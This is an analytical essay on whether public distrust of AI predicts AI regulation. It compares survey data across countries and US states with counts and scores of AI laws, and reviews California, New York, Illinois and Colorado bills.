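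Pew also asked whether people trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The 2025 medians across countries were 53% for the EU, 37% for the US and 27% for China. Greeks and Nigerians trusted all three more than their own country. In Greece, 38% trusted the EU, 37% the US and 34% China, while 22% trusted Greece. In Nigeria, 79% trusted the US and 79% trusted China, while 46% trusted Nigeria. Only 7% of Japanese trusted China.

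The order was different in the seven middle-income countries where Pew asked the question about foreign regulators in 2026. The News International reports median trust of 43% for China, 35% for the US and 34% for the EU. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China the most. The 2025 survey covered a different set of countries, so the difference doesn't show that the world has moved towards China. However, Moira Fagan of Pew said that views of China had improved in many middle-income countries over the previous year.

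These questions are a poor measure of attitudes to AI policy because people mostly answer them according to what they think of the power in question. Among Poles with a favourable view of the EU, 61% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, 57% of people who like the US trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of people who dislike it. Few of these respondents can have known that the EU had passed an AI Act and the US had passed nothing comparable.

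These answers may still matter for the future of the EU's rules. About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with about four in ten Greeks and Italians, who were far more worried about AI. In Germany, 43% of people who like the far-right Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on AI, against 78% of everyone else. A government that wanted to weaken the AI Act could more easily win support by appealing to dislike of the EU than to enthusiasm for AI.

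### Richer and more democratic countries worry more

Pew's 2025 figures show more concern about AI in richer countries, but the link is weaker than Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* suggests when it uses those figures to describe richer countries as consistently more pessimistic. The median share of people who were mainly concerned was 36% in the 16 countries the World Bank classes as high-income and 31% in the nine middle-income countries. Brazil, a middle-income country, was almost as worried as the US, while Israel and South Korea, both high-income, were among the least worried.

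The gap is wider on other questions. In the Melbourne study, 39% of people in advanced economies were willing to trust AI systems, against 57% in emerging ones. In Pew's 2026 survey, large majorities of Americans and Australians expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, but Nigerians were almost evenly split, with 26% expecting fewer jobs and 27% more. A country's income therefore predicts distrust and economic fear better than it predicts the general feeling that Pew's main question measures. This is plausible, since AI threatens office work and rich countries have more of it.

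Worry about AI also tends to be higher in democracies. Freedom House, a US organisation that rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, rated 18 of Pew's 25 countries "free" in 2025 and the other seven (Hungary, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Turkey) less than free. The median share of people who were mainly concerned was 38% in the free countries and 31% in the others, and none of the seven had a share above 35%. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) also link worry about AI to both income and democracy. But income and democracy are hard to separate in Pew's data, because all the less free countries except Hungary are middle-income.

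Democracy is a likely confounder for the same reason that income is. A free press reports on AI scandals, which worries people and also pressures ministers to act. Opposition parties and courts have similar effects. A democracy could therefore have both a worried public and a strict AI law even if its legislators weren't responding to public distrust. In less free countries, people may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they don't trust the government, so surveys may understate distrust.

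Shared language could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Economics Observatory finds that other English-speaking countries are nearly as sceptical as the US. This is true of Australia (49%) and Canada (45%), but Britain, at 39%, is level with Spain and Argentina. The US, Australia, Canada and Britain all lack a comprehensive AI law. If people in these countries worry more because they read the same American news, and their governments regulate less because they share a preference for light rules on business, distrust would correlate with weaker regulation without either causing the other.

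The standard remedy is a regression, a statistical model that estimates the link between worry and law while holding income, democracy and other factors constant. A regression needs enough countries that differ on one factor and match on the rest, and Pew's sample has few such countries. The nine EU members in the sample share the AI Act, all are high-income, and eight are "free", so the model can hardly separate the effect of being rich and free from the effect of being in the EU.

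### How much people in one country agree

The ISSP study provides the best evidence on how much a person's country has to do with their view of AI. Bautista and colleagues estimate that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest is variation among people who live in the same country.

That share, called the intraclass correlation, comes from a statistical model that gives each country its own level of worry and includes nothing else. With yes-or-no outcomes such as worried or not worried, the usual formula is

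ICC = V / (V + 3.29)

where V is the variance between countries, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of worried people to the rest), and 3.29 is the fixed variance that the model assigns to individuals. An ICC of 7% gives a V of about 0.25, and its square root, 0.5, is the typical distance of a country from the average. Starting from an average of 60% worried, a country that far above the average would have 71% worried, and one that far below would have 48%.

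Countries can differ substantially even if country accounts for only 5 to 7% of the variation in answers. A difference between 48% and 71% is large in politics because it separates a minority from a solid majority. Random error in individual answers also adds to the variation within countries, so the true share due to country is probably somewhat higher.

A distrustful country is at most one where distrust is more common, not one whose people all share the same attitude. In the ISSP's ranking on jobs, Finland is near the bottom with roughly 43% worried, compared with 68% in the US. If you picked one person from each country at random, both or neither would be worried in about 47% of pairs. Only the American would be worried in about 39%, and only the Finn in 14%.

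Concern about AI can vary more within a country than between countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is wider than the 34-point gap between the US and South Korea, which were at opposite ends of the country ranking. Concern also differed by gender in Britain, where 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned.

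For regulation, this works in two ways. A legislature responds to the size of the worried group, and a 25-point difference in that size could matter a good deal however much individuals vary. But every country in the ISSP study has a large worried group, so a politician who wants to campaign on AI can find an audience in Finland too. (Lundgren and Tallberg have run an experiment in seven countries on how the design of AI regulation affects public support for it.)

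### Who answers, and when

The two Pew surveys and the ISSP rely mainly on probability samples. Researchers pick people at random, for example from phone numbers or addresses, so that nearly everyone has a known chance of selection. Ipsos and the Melbourne researchers recruited mostly from online panels of people who signed up to take surveys. A polling company can weight a panel to match the population's age and sex, but it cannot easily correct for members spending more time online.

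A survey panel with too many heavy internet users can understate concern about AI. In Greece, 20% of people who are online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, against 52% of those who go online less often. The national figure of 47% implies that roughly one Greek in six is online almost constantly. A panel in which half the members were online that often would put Greek concern at about 36%, and Greece would drop from fifth to tenth among Pew's 25 countries.

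The error can also make a country look more pessimistic. In many middle-income countries, according to TechSpot, wealthier and better educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because others were unsure. An online panel there would exaggerate pessimism about jobs and understate general concern. Rankings are least reliable when they mix rich countries, where nearly everyone is online, with poorer ones, where the panel is an urban elite.

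Probability samples also have problems. Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries and face to face in 10, and used randomly recruited panels in Australia and the US. Some people give politer answers to an interviewer than they would type into a form. In the US, Pew asked one group about regulators in March 2025 and a different group about their feelings about AI in June, so the data can't show whether worried Americans trust their government less.

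The dates are a more serious weakness in the ISSP study. Its members collected data for the 2024 module at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, and Americans answered in 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so a country surveyed before most people had heard of it may look calmer than one surveyed three years later only because of the timing.

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. A survey that compared the 2021 US figure with 2025 figures from other countries would have put the US in the middle of the ranking.

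General concern about AI among Americans has stayed flat since 2023, but the share who expect AI to mean fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%. Researchers looking for the effect of opinion on American policy in these years would therefore find either no change in opinion or a clear rise in pessimism, depending on which question they used.

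For most other countries we don't yet have even that much. The median share of people mainly concerned about AI rose from 34% in Pew's 2025 survey to 37% in 2026, but Pew added countries between the two surveys, which could account for the whole rise. The only safe method is to compare the same countries in both years, and Pew's 2026 report describes growing concern only "in some places".

The age group most worried about AI may also be changing. In 2025, older people were more likely than young adults to be mainly concerned about AI in 18 of Pew's 25 countries. By 2026, people aged 18 to 34 in several countries, including Canada, France, India and Sweden, were more afraid than older people of losing jobs to AI, and Ipsos found younger people more nervous about AI and less excited by it. The questions differ, so older people may still be more worried on Pew's general measure. If worry is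 shifting to the young, politicians may feel less pressure from it than the national averages suggest, because young people vote less than older people in most democracies.

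## Comparing countries: public concern and AI law

To compare AI law with public opinion, researchers have to quantify the law by counting statutes or scoring them. There doesn't seem to be a published study that regresses these counts or scores on opinion. The closest studies try to explain opinion instead. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025), for example, uses trust in institutions, education and other factors to explain what people in 20 economies think of AI. Public data are available for the missing comparison, but the result depends heavily on how good the counts or scores are.

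### Counting laws

The most widely cited count of AI-related laws is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It uses the Digital Policy Alert database and covers laws that G20 countries passed from 2016 to 2025. The United States passed the most, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17.

A country can top this table without regulating AI strictly. The American Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, counts as much as South Korea's whole framework act. Laws that promote AI count too. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan passed one in 2025 that relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure and has no penalties for private companies. Stanford HAI warns that the number of laws does not measure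 their significance, and that a large bill with several AI provisions counts only once. The text also describes Russia as having passed very few AI laws, if any, but the chart shows five, as many as Germany.

China has one law in this count. Yet Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026), which covers 14 jurisdictions, describes China as the most extensive example of a country that imposes binding AI rules by amending existing laws or issuing secondary legislation. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) also places China among the six jurisdictions that have introduced the most AI laws. The sources probably differ because a count of statutes misses the rules that Chinese regulators issue. The chart has no entry for the EU, so it seems to leave out the AI Act. It also seems to leave out the 150 AI-related laws that American states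 passed in 2025.

### Scoring laws

Scores can in principle capture strictness, but most of the available ones measure something else as well.

The AI Regulation Map covers 196 countries. In *AI Regulation Map*, Ria, a software engineer in Chile with no background in policy, explains that the language model Claude does the research every month and rates each country from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. One of them is enforcement, which few other measures try to capture. Nobody has audited the scores, and Ria says that the model can misread or miss things, especially in other languages. A 5 means the level of the two or three most advanced jurisdictions at the time of scoring, so a country's score can fall when the leaders move ahead, even if its own law hasn't changed. This is a serious problem for tracking countries over time. The policy tools dimension also rewards funding, which has little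 to do with strictness.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research organisation, sorts 90 countries into five tiers using 12 metrics, which Rotenberg (2026) lists in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*. Seven metrics concern endorsing or implementing international documents such as the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and none directly measures whether a country has a binding AI law. Canada is in the top tier although its AI bill failed, and Rotenberg even lists the bill among the country's strengths. South Korea, which passed its AI framework act in December 2024, was one of the five leaders in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) but is missing from the top tier Rotenberg lists for 2026. The US is in the third tier, perhaps partly because of its state laws, as Whitford (2026) suggests in *States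 help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*.

A test that used CAIDP's tiers would also be partly circular. The metrics give credit for human rights and public participation, so democracies score well, and people in democracies tend to be more worried about AI. The tiers would probably correlate with public concern even if concern had no effect on law.

*AI legislation*, a comparison by the consumer website Comparitech, scores 178 countries out of 14. EU members get 12 or 13, South Korea 10 and the US 4. This is closer to a measure of legal strictness, but a country gets one point for fines of any size. South Korea's fines, of just over $20,000, earn the same point as the EU's, which can reach more than $40 million or 7% of a company's global turnover. The comparison gives two points for protecting the environment and two for protecting workers, but none for testing models for dangerous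 capabilities or reporting serious incidents. A country could therefore regulate frontier AI strictly and add little to its score.

The best work on how strict AI laws are examines them provision by provision. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. They recorded each jurisdiction's provisions in four areas: systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions, and serious incident reporting. Sixteen of the 20 have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. None of the jurisdictions studied outside the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

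This result makes it hard to correlate public concern with the safety regulation of frontier AI, because regulation barely varies across the sample on this strictest and most relevant measure. The EU would score one and everyone else zero. The study doesn't cover the US and China, where the leading developers are.

### The correlation, worked through

Pew's 2025 survey and the AI Index have 16 countries in common. For each country, the table below shows the share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI, the number of AI laws in the index, and whether a comprehensive, binding AI law applies. Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey are missing from the index's chart and are counted as having no AI laws.

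| Country | Mainly concerned, 2025 | AI laws passed, 2016–25 | Comprehensive binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 25 | No |
| Italy | 50% | 9 | Yes (EU) |
| Australia | 49% | 2 | No |
| Brazil | 48% | 3 | No |
| Canada | 45% | 1 | No |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 6 | No |
| Argentina | 39% | 1 | No |
| France | 35% | 10 | Yes (EU) |
| Mexico | 35% | 0 | No |
| Indonesia | 32% | 0 | No |
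| South Africa | 30% | 0 | No |
| Germany | 29% | 5 | Yes (EU) |
| Japan | 28% | 10 | No |
| Turkey | 26% | 0 | No |
| India | 19% | 1 | No |
| South Korea | 16% | 17 | Yes |

The formula for the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x is a country's concern, y is its number of laws, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, 35.6% and 5.6 laws. Each country adds one product to the top of the fraction. The American product is about +279, because the US is far above average on both. South Korea's is about −223, because it is far below average on concern and far above on laws. The other 14 countries together add only 64. The total is 120, the bottom of the fraction is 1,160, and r is 0.10.

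There is almost no relationship between public concern and the number of AI laws, and the slight one that exists depends on two countries whose effects nearly cancel out. On the best-fitting line, the 34-point increase in concern from South Korea's level to America's corresponds to about two more laws in ten years.

Other reasonable ways of doing the calculation give quite different answers.

| Version | Countries | Correlation |
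|---|---|---|
| All countries | 16 | 0.10 |
| Without the United States | 15 | −0.24 |
| Without South Korea | 15 | 0.39 |
| Without either | 14 | 0.16 |
| Without the four countries missing from the chart | 12 | −0.03 |
| High-income countries only | 9 | −0.13 |
| Using each country's rank on both measures | 16 | 0.19 |
| Counting "equally concerned and excited" as concern | 16 | 0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. With 16 countries, a correlation would need to be about 0.5 to reach significance. The 95% confidence interval around 0.10 runs from about −0.41 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative link to a fairly strong positive one.

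The nine high-income countries passed an average of 9.4 AI laws each, and the seven middle-income countries passed 0.7. People in the high-income countries were also somewhat more worried, averaging 38% compared with 33%. Income alone could therefore produce a positive correlation between worry and AI laws across all 16 countries. Among the nine high-income countries, there is no positive correlation.

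The figure of 0.33 in the last row depends heavily on India and Turkey, so it supports the common view less than it appears to. Many people in both countries gave Pew no answer, which lowers the combined share of concerned and mixed responses, and neither country has more than one AI law in the index.

The result also depends on which survey is used. In early 2025 the polling company Morning Consult asked people in 19 countries whether AI was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country. Its *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that South Africa had one of the highest levels of fear, whereas South Africa ranked 18th of 25 in Pew's survey. If South Africa had scored 50% on Pew's question instead of 30%, the correlation across the 16 countries would be about 0.01.

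### Trying better measures of law

Comparing countries by whether they have a comprehensive, binding AI law avoids counting minor laws. Ten of the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey have one, nine through EU membership and the tenth, South Korea, through its own law. On average, 35.1% of adults in those ten were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 34.4% in the other 15. If Japan is counted in the first group because of its promotion act, the averages are 34.5% and 34.9%. In this sample, public concern therefore doesn't predict whether a country has such a law.

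The closest published substitute for the count is the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which scores 135 countries out of 100. The full results are in the index's data, but its press release, Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, gives scores only for the leading countries in each region. Pew surveyed eleven of those countries, including Italy (72.7), France (70.3), Brazil (63.3), the US (53.3), South Korea (47.7) and Kenya (39.5). Across the eleven, the correlation between score and public concern is 0.47.

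Scores for four more countries can be estimated from the same release's ranking of the world's top 15. Germany and Britain rank between the Netherlands (69.6) and Brazil (63.3), and Spain and Greece rank between Brazil and Chile (61.9). Assigning each the midpoint of its range brings the total to 15 countries and gives a correlation of about 0.41, still below the 0.51 needed for statistical significance. The correlation drops to 0.24 without Nigeria and Kenya, the two poorest countries in the group.

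This is the most favourable result for the common view, but it's hard to read much into it. The sample consists mostly of countries that do well on the index, so any countries with weak regulation and worried publics are missing. The index also doesn't measure strictness. Trust and safety is only one of its five equally weighted dimensions, and its indicators include 15 for "enabling conditions" and five for the work of civil society organisations. Of the 215 recent AI frameworks in its evidence, 164 are not binding. The non-binding share is 78% in the Global South and 42% in the Global North, which suggests that income would distort a measure of binding law at least as much as it distorts the count.

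Some governments writing demanding AI rules don't have especially worried publics. Schwab and colleagues note that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the heaviest obligations on AI providers in their sample, but in Pew's survey 31% of Kenyans and 24% of Nigerians were mainly concerned about AI, both below the median. Brazil, where 48% were mainly concerned, fits the common view better, since it is legislating ahead of several G7 members. Drafts often get weaker before they pass, though, and some may never pass.

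### One law for nine countries

EU members share the AI Act, so it can't reflect differences in their levels of concern, which range from 29% in Germany to 50% in Italy. The ten countries with comprehensive laws represent only two decisions, one in Brussels and one in Seoul. If we count the EU as one case and average its nine surveyed members, there are two cases with a law, the EU at 37% and South Korea at 16%, and 15 without one, which average 34%. Two cases are too few to say anything about the effect of opinion. Comparitech's scores have the same problem, because the eleven Pew countries with known scores represent only three lawmaking systems.

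Merging France, Germany and Italy into one case in the count of AI laws changes the correlation only from 0.10 to 0.07, because the count covers national laws. Inside the EU, a link between distrust and regulation could show up in those laws. Italy, the most worried EU member in Pew's survey, was the first to pass its own AI law, in September 2025, and it requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI. Greece, the next most worried, introduced rules in 2022 that require employers to tell staff and job applicants when AI influences decisions about them. But France, with average concern, has made it a crime to distribute certain AI-generated images of people without their consent and has passed one more AI law than Italy. Finding out whether there is a pattern would require comparing all 27 members, and the AI Act limits how far their national laws can go beyond it.

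Enforcement could be a better test, since the EU's rules leave much of it to national authorities. If distrust matters, countries with more distrustful publics would probably give these authorities more staff and money and impose more fines. This comparison won't work for frontier AI, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models for the whole EU, which will therefore remain a single case.

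### Whether regulation changes trust

All of these comparisons also measure public concern after most of the laws had passed. Of the 96 AI laws in the AI Index's count, 85 date from before 2025, when Pew did its interviews. The comparisons only work if concern in 2025 is a good guide to concern several years earlier, and in the US, at least, it rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

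Given the order of events, laws could also be affecting how people feel about AI. In *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Howell (2025) discusses an analysis of a 2023 Ipsos survey of 31 countries, in which the best predictor of low trust in AI was how democratic a country was. Howell asks, without testing it, whether people in rich democracies trust AI less because governments have not yet regulated it.

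The 2023 data are evidence against AI law as the explanation for differences in trust between countries. Howell points out that no country in that group had a formal institution regulating AI at the time. Trust still varied widely among them, so something else must have caused most of the difference. People in democracies may be used to strong consumer protection and miss it when a new technology arrives without any, but that would be an effect of their other laws.

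In early 2025, Europeans were no calmer about AI than people in similar countries without a law like the AI Act. In the average EU member that Pew surveyed, 37% were mainly concerned, against 35% in the average of the seven other high-income countries. This suggests that the Act had not reassured Europeans, but it had been in force for less than a year, and only its bans on certain practices and its rules on AI literacy applied, so few people can have noticed any difference.

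Europeans trusted the EU slightly more as an AI regulator than outsiders did. Poushter and colleagues reported a median of 54% in the nine member countries surveyed and 48% elsewhere. The gap could mean that having a law builds confidence in the regulator, but people answer such questions largely according to what they think of the EU, and some people outside Europe had no opinion.

Morning Consult found that trust in technology companies declined steadily through 2024 and early 2025 across nine developed countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. This runs against the reassurance theory, because the EU adopted the AI Act and began to apply it in the same period. However, the published figures are averages for all nine countries, so trust may have held up better in the four EU countries, and the question was about the whole technology industry. Morning Consult suggests that privacy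 problems, monopolistic practices and the political activities of well-known chief executives may have contributed to the decline. Any effect of the Act would have been small compared with those.

American concern also stayed flat when Biden's executive order was issued and when it was revoked. This is a weak test of whether regulation reassures people, because most people never hear what an executive order contains and can't be reassured by rules they don't know about. The same may be true of many AI laws.

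This evidence is indirect, and much of it predates any serious enforcement, so it can't rule out that regulation will reassure people later. It does suggest that any such effect has so far been too weak to hide a large link between distrust and regulation. South Korea should soon provide better evidence. Its framework act took effect in January 2026, and Pew asked South Koreans the same question about AI in early 2025 and again in 2026. If concern fell more there than in similar countries such as Japan, that would be a first sign that regulation reassures people, though a change in one country could have many other causes.

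### What a real test would need

A convincing test would follow the same countries for years and ask whether a rise in concern comes before stricter law. In its simplest form the model would be

S(c, t+k) = a(c) + b(t) + β·D(c, t) + γ·Y(c, t) + δ·V(c, t) + error

where S is the strictness of AI law in country c, D is public distrust or concern k years earlier, Y is national income and V is how democratic the country is. The term a(c) is a separate constant for each country, so the model compares each country with its own past and ignores permanent differences such as legal tradition. The term b(t) does the same for each year and absorbs shocks that hit everyone, like the release of ChatGPT. The common view predicts that β is positive. To test for reassurance, researchers would swap the two main variables and ask whether stricter law comes before a fall in concern.

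Most of the data needed exist in some form. The latest release from V-Dem, an academic project that measures democracy, scores 179 countries for 2025, and the World Bank publishes income data. According to V-Dem, most countries are about as democratic as they were ten years ago, so the country constants would already account for much of the effect of democracy. To measure the strictness of law, researchers could extend Schwab and colleagues' provision-by-provision coding to earlier years and to the US and China.

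Opinion data are the weak point in this comparison, because Pew has asked its question in many countries only in 2025 and 2026. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* draws on AI SHARE, a database of survey questions about AI from 2014 to 2023. It could extend the opinion data to earlier years where pollsters repeated a question with the same wording, which is most likely in the US and Britain and much less likely in countries like Kenya.

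Researchers would also have to choose dates carefully. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, so a test for new laws one year after a rise in concern would miss laws that take that long. It would be better to record when a government first proposed a bill, when the bill passed and when enforcement began. The data should also include failed bills, because distrust might well push politicians to propose laws that then fail, and a dataset of only enacted laws would record that as no response. Comparitech found 47 countries working on national AI legislation, and in Argentina one AI bill has expired and another has stalled.

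Even with good data, a cross-country test would have to count the EU as one unit for the AI Act, and most countries pass no major AI law in most years. Distinguishing a modest effect from none would take several more years of surveys. Until then, forecasters have no reliable cross-country estimate for predicting a country's AI law from its level of public concern, and a starting guess of almost no effect fits the data about as well as any other.

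## US states, ballot measures and the 2026 elections

Comparing American states avoids several of the problems that spoil comparisons between countries. A pollster can ask the same question in the same language and the same month in every state, and no group of states shares a single AI law as EU members share the AI Act. Each state's laws are therefore close to a separate decision, except where legislators copy one another's bills.

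### Opinion and law in fifty states

The Civic Health and Institutions Project, a group of academic pollsters, surveyed nearly 21,000 adults online, according to the Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025). Among other questions, the pollsters asked whether the federal government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In every state, more people feared too little regulation than too much. Nationally, 41% feared too little and 27% too much, with about a third unsure, according to Stanford HAI.

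The number of AI laws varies far more between states than public opinion does. Stanford HAI counts 62 passed in California from 2016 to 2025, more than double any other state's total, and none in Missouri or Rhode Island. The table shows nine states, ordered by the share of people who thought regulation would not go far enough, highest first. A frontier safety law here is one that requires developers of the most capable models to adopt safety plans and report serious incidents.

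| State | Regulation won't go far enough | Regulation will go too far | AI laws, 2016–25 | Frontier safety law passed by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 48% | 20% | 0 | No |
| Washington | 48% | 24% | 12 | No |
| Minnesota | 47% | 25% | 5 | No |
| Colorado | 43% | 29% | 11 | No |
| Illinois | 41% | 25% | 15 | Yes |
| California | 39% | 28% | 62 | Yes |
| Texas | 37% | 29% | 17 | No |
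| New York | 36% | 31% | 18 | Yes |
| Mississippi | 34% | 28% | 9 | No |

Stanford HAI charts opinion on AI regulation for 39 states, leaving out eleven small ones such as Rhode Island. In those 39 states, the correlation between the share of people who say regulation won't go far enough and the number of AI laws is −0.09, or −0.03 without California. The seven states where that share was 45% or more passed an average of 5 laws each, compared with about 9 in the eight states where it was 37% or less. New York, where opinion was most evenly split, has a frontier safety law, while Missouri, where it was most lopsided, had no AI law of any kind.

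Comparing states is a cleaner test than comparing countries, but it has limited statistical power because opinion hardly differs between states. State scores have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and with an average of around 420 respondents per state, sampling error alone would produce about 2.4. Missouri's true share could easily be 44% rather than the measured 48%, and much of the ranking is noise. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.40 to 0.23, so a weak positive link is possible but a strong one is unlikely, even after some allowance for the noise.

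The question and the count also don't match very well, because people answered about federal regulation and the count covers state laws. Stanford HAI includes a state law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and it doesn't distinguish laws that restrict AI from laws that protect it. Montana's total, for example, includes a 2025 act that limits the government's power to restrict computing.

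### What separates the active states

If public opinion doesn't explain which states legislate, party control and wealth might. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, studied 385 AI bills using qualitative comparative analysis, which searches for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. They found that states tended to introduce many bills if they had either a Democratic-leaning electorate and a young population, or high income and a Democratic governor. New York, California and Illinois fit both descriptions. States with Republican-leaning electorates introduced few bills, as did states with older and poorer populations.

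Another possible explanation is legislative capacity, meaning lawmakers' staff, pay and time in session. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, counted AI bills in 43 states in 2023 and 2024 and found high numbers in well-resourced, Democratic-controlled legislatures such as those of California, New York and Massachusetts. Among the exceptions, Virginia ranked 33rd on capacity but 5th on AI bills.

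These comparisons mostly cover introduced bills, and a single legislator can introduce one. Enacted laws show a different pattern. Utah, which Langehennig lists among the legislatures with the least capacity, passed 24 AI laws by 2025, the fourth-highest total. North Dakota introduced a single AI bill in Langehennig's data but has 12 laws in Stanford HAI's longer count. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* combined state adoption with legislators' votes and found that rising unemployment and inflation were associated with less AI policymaking. Its supplementary results on how far bills advanced show a negative coefficient for legislative capacity and a positive one for unified Democratic control, but both are only weakly significant.

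Party seems to matter more for what kind of AI law a state passes than for whether it passes one. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July 2026. At least one had passed in about 69% of the states where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, and in 61% of those where Republicans did. Fourteen states had passed laws on companion chatbots (programs that act as friends or partners), eight under Republican control and six under Democratic. But Democrats run all three states with frontier safety laws.

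The effect of industry presence is harder to judge because California is almost the only case. Hosting the leading developers gives the state expert staff, a reason to care and power over the companies, but it also gives the companies a reason to lobby there. In a Carnegie Endowment (2025) survey, most Californians said AI was important to the state's economic growth, while also expressing anxiety about its effects. That combination may partly explain why Californians are slightly less likely than average to think regulation won't go far enough.

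### SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE

SB 1047 was California's first and strictest attempt at frontier regulation. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments, many suggested by Anthropic, that dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress.

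Poll results on California's SB 1047 depended heavily on who paid for the poll. Supporters' polls found large majorities in favour, while one for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found more people against it than for it. Most respondents had probably not heard of the bill before an interviewer described it, so they were reacting to the description. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of their use.

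Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, whose June 2025 report warned of "irreversible harms" and recommended transparency and whistleblower protection. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, follows that advice. Large developers must publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents to the state and not punish employees who raise concerns. The law has no audit or shutdown requirement and no special liability for catastrophes. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, which is very little for a firm with billions in revenue. But in one respect the law goes further than the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require developers to publish their security protocols, as UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* points out. It also cites a Politico report that the bill came out of months of intense discussions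 with the industry, including Meta, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar process in one year. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Tech companies and investors pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it, and she signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the text much closer to California's. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) showed the law with the agreed amendments in January, before the legislature had voted on them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

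Public opinion on AI in both states was probably much the same when the strict version failed as when the milder one passed, so it can't explain the different outcomes. How much the companies and the governors would accept did change. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics. The public can make a governor reluctant to be seen doing nothing, but it has no view on whether the fine should be $1 million or $10 million.

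Illinois is a partial exception. In 2026 its legislature passed SB 315, which copies the California and New York requirements and adds yearly third-party audits. The startup lobby group Engine, in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), reports that the audits begin in 2028 and that OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar ones. So the third state passed a stricter law than the first two, with less resistance. Perhaps OpenAI expected to write safety plans and report incidents anyway and preferred a single template to several. Public opinion in Illinois can't explain this outcome, because at 41% the state was exactly average.

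Broader laws have also weakened over time. Colorado's 2024 act against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and housing never came into force in its original form, because legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026. Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader who had sponsored the 2024 act, told CBS News that it had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Texas legislators removed most of the duties on private companies from their own bill before passing it in 2025. Stanford HAI counts a law for each of these states, regardless of how much was removed. The first draft of a state bill is close to an upper limit on how strict the resulting law will be.

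### Washington against the states

In 2025 a group of Republican senators tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by adding a moratorium to a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Public opinion may be only part of the reason, because many Republican governors had also asked Congress to drop the moratorium. A senator could also vote against it without supporting any particular AI rule.

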